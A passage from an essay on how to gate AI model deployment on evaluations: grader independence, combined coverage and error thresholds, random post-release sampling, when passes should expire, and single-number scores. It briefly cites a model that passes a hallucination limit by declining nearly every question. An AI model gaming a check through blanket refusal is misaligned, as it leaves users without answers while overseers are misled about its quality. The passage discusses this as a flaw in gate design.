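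The grader should also be independent of the developer. The three judges on the legal benchmark are models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Anthropic, which all have models in the ranking. Artificial Analysis found little sign that the judges favoured their own companies' models, and it averages all three to limit any bias. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes the judges share, which work by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim suggests are common. Only people who know the subject can find those mistakes, by checking a sample of the verdicts.

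Independent evaluators can also get different results from the same benchmark. Vals AI runs Harvey's test with an improved version of Harvey's software, and warns that its scores aren't comparable with those of Artificial Analysis, which uses its own agent software and leaves out Harvey's custom tools. A contract requiring "15% on Harvey's benchmark" would therefore be ambiguous unless it specified who runs the test and which version.

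Whatever the test, the gate should set both a minimum coverage and a maximum error rate. A limit on the hallucination rate alone would pass MiniCPM5-1B, which declined to answer almost everything. The gate could instead require a model to answer at least 60% of questions and get at most 3% of those answers wrong, which is much harder to satisfy by declining. On 10,000 questions, a model that only just met both conditions would give 6,000 answers, 180 of them wrong.

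### Checking outputs after release

Tests before release can't cover later changes in what people ask. A gate could therefore allow deployment only if people keep checking a random sample of outputs in use. The sample has to be random because users complain only about the errors they notice.

Suppose a service releases 10,000 answers a day with an error rate of 2%, and experts check 300 of them each month. They should find about six errors. If they raise an alarm at 11 or more, they will raise a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the true error rate doubles to 4%, they have about a two-thirds chance of noticing in the first month and nearly a 90% chance within two. Until they notice, the service will give about 6,000 more wrong answers a month. Checking more answers each month would reveal the change sooner.

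*NIST AI 800-4* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for this kind of monitoring as nascent. The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and the July amendment to the Act gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a single template, so that makers can adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. As a result, buyers may be unable to compare audit results.

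### When should a pass expire?

A pass should lapse when the system changes, because the evidence is about the old version. The July amendment applies a version of this idea to high-risk systems already on the market when the new duties start. They may stay on sale without meeting those duties unless their design changes significantly, in which case the full requirements apply. Deciding which changes are significant is difficult. Swapping one language model for another probably should count, but a small change in settings can matter too.

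On the legal benchmark, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0% at maximum effort, 13.3% at high effort and 8.1% at medium effort. An operator who switched from maximum to medium effort to save money would lose almost half the score while still using the same model. A pass should therefore specify the model version, settings, tools and instructions, and the operator should have to repeat at least part of the test when any of these changes.

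Frequent releases make expert checking expensive. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra as released in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If an operator always wanted the newest model and needed 500 hours of expert checking to support a claim of less than one error in a thousand, it would have to pay for those hours again after two months.

### The case for a single number

The best argument for a simpler gate is the burden of all these requirements. A clinic with no technical staff can look up one published score in a minute, but it can't run private tests or audit hundreds of answers a month. If the law required all this, small organisations might give up useful systems or use them without telling anyone.

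With a single number, a developer also knows before starting what it has to achieve, and a regulator who applies that number to everyone has little room for favouritism. By contrast, outsiders can't tell how far Astra fell below OpenAI's bar, or whether another model with the same results would have passed.

Averaging several tests can also rank models by overall quality more precisely than any one of the tests. If three 500-question tests each have a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and their errors are independent, the standard error of their average is 1.8/√3, or about 1.0 point. Another way to gain precision is to fit a statistical model to the results. NIST did this for 22 language models on three benchmarks, and in many cases measured the uncertainty in their scores more precisely than current techniques do.

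These are good reasons to use a single number for rejecting models. If a model does badly on a cheap public test, a hospital can drop it without using any expert time, and mistakenly dropping a good model is usually tolerable when there are others to choose from. Accepting a model because of one number is riskier, since an average can hide a weakness that matters for the job. The hospital could save the private questions and expert graders for the last two or three models.
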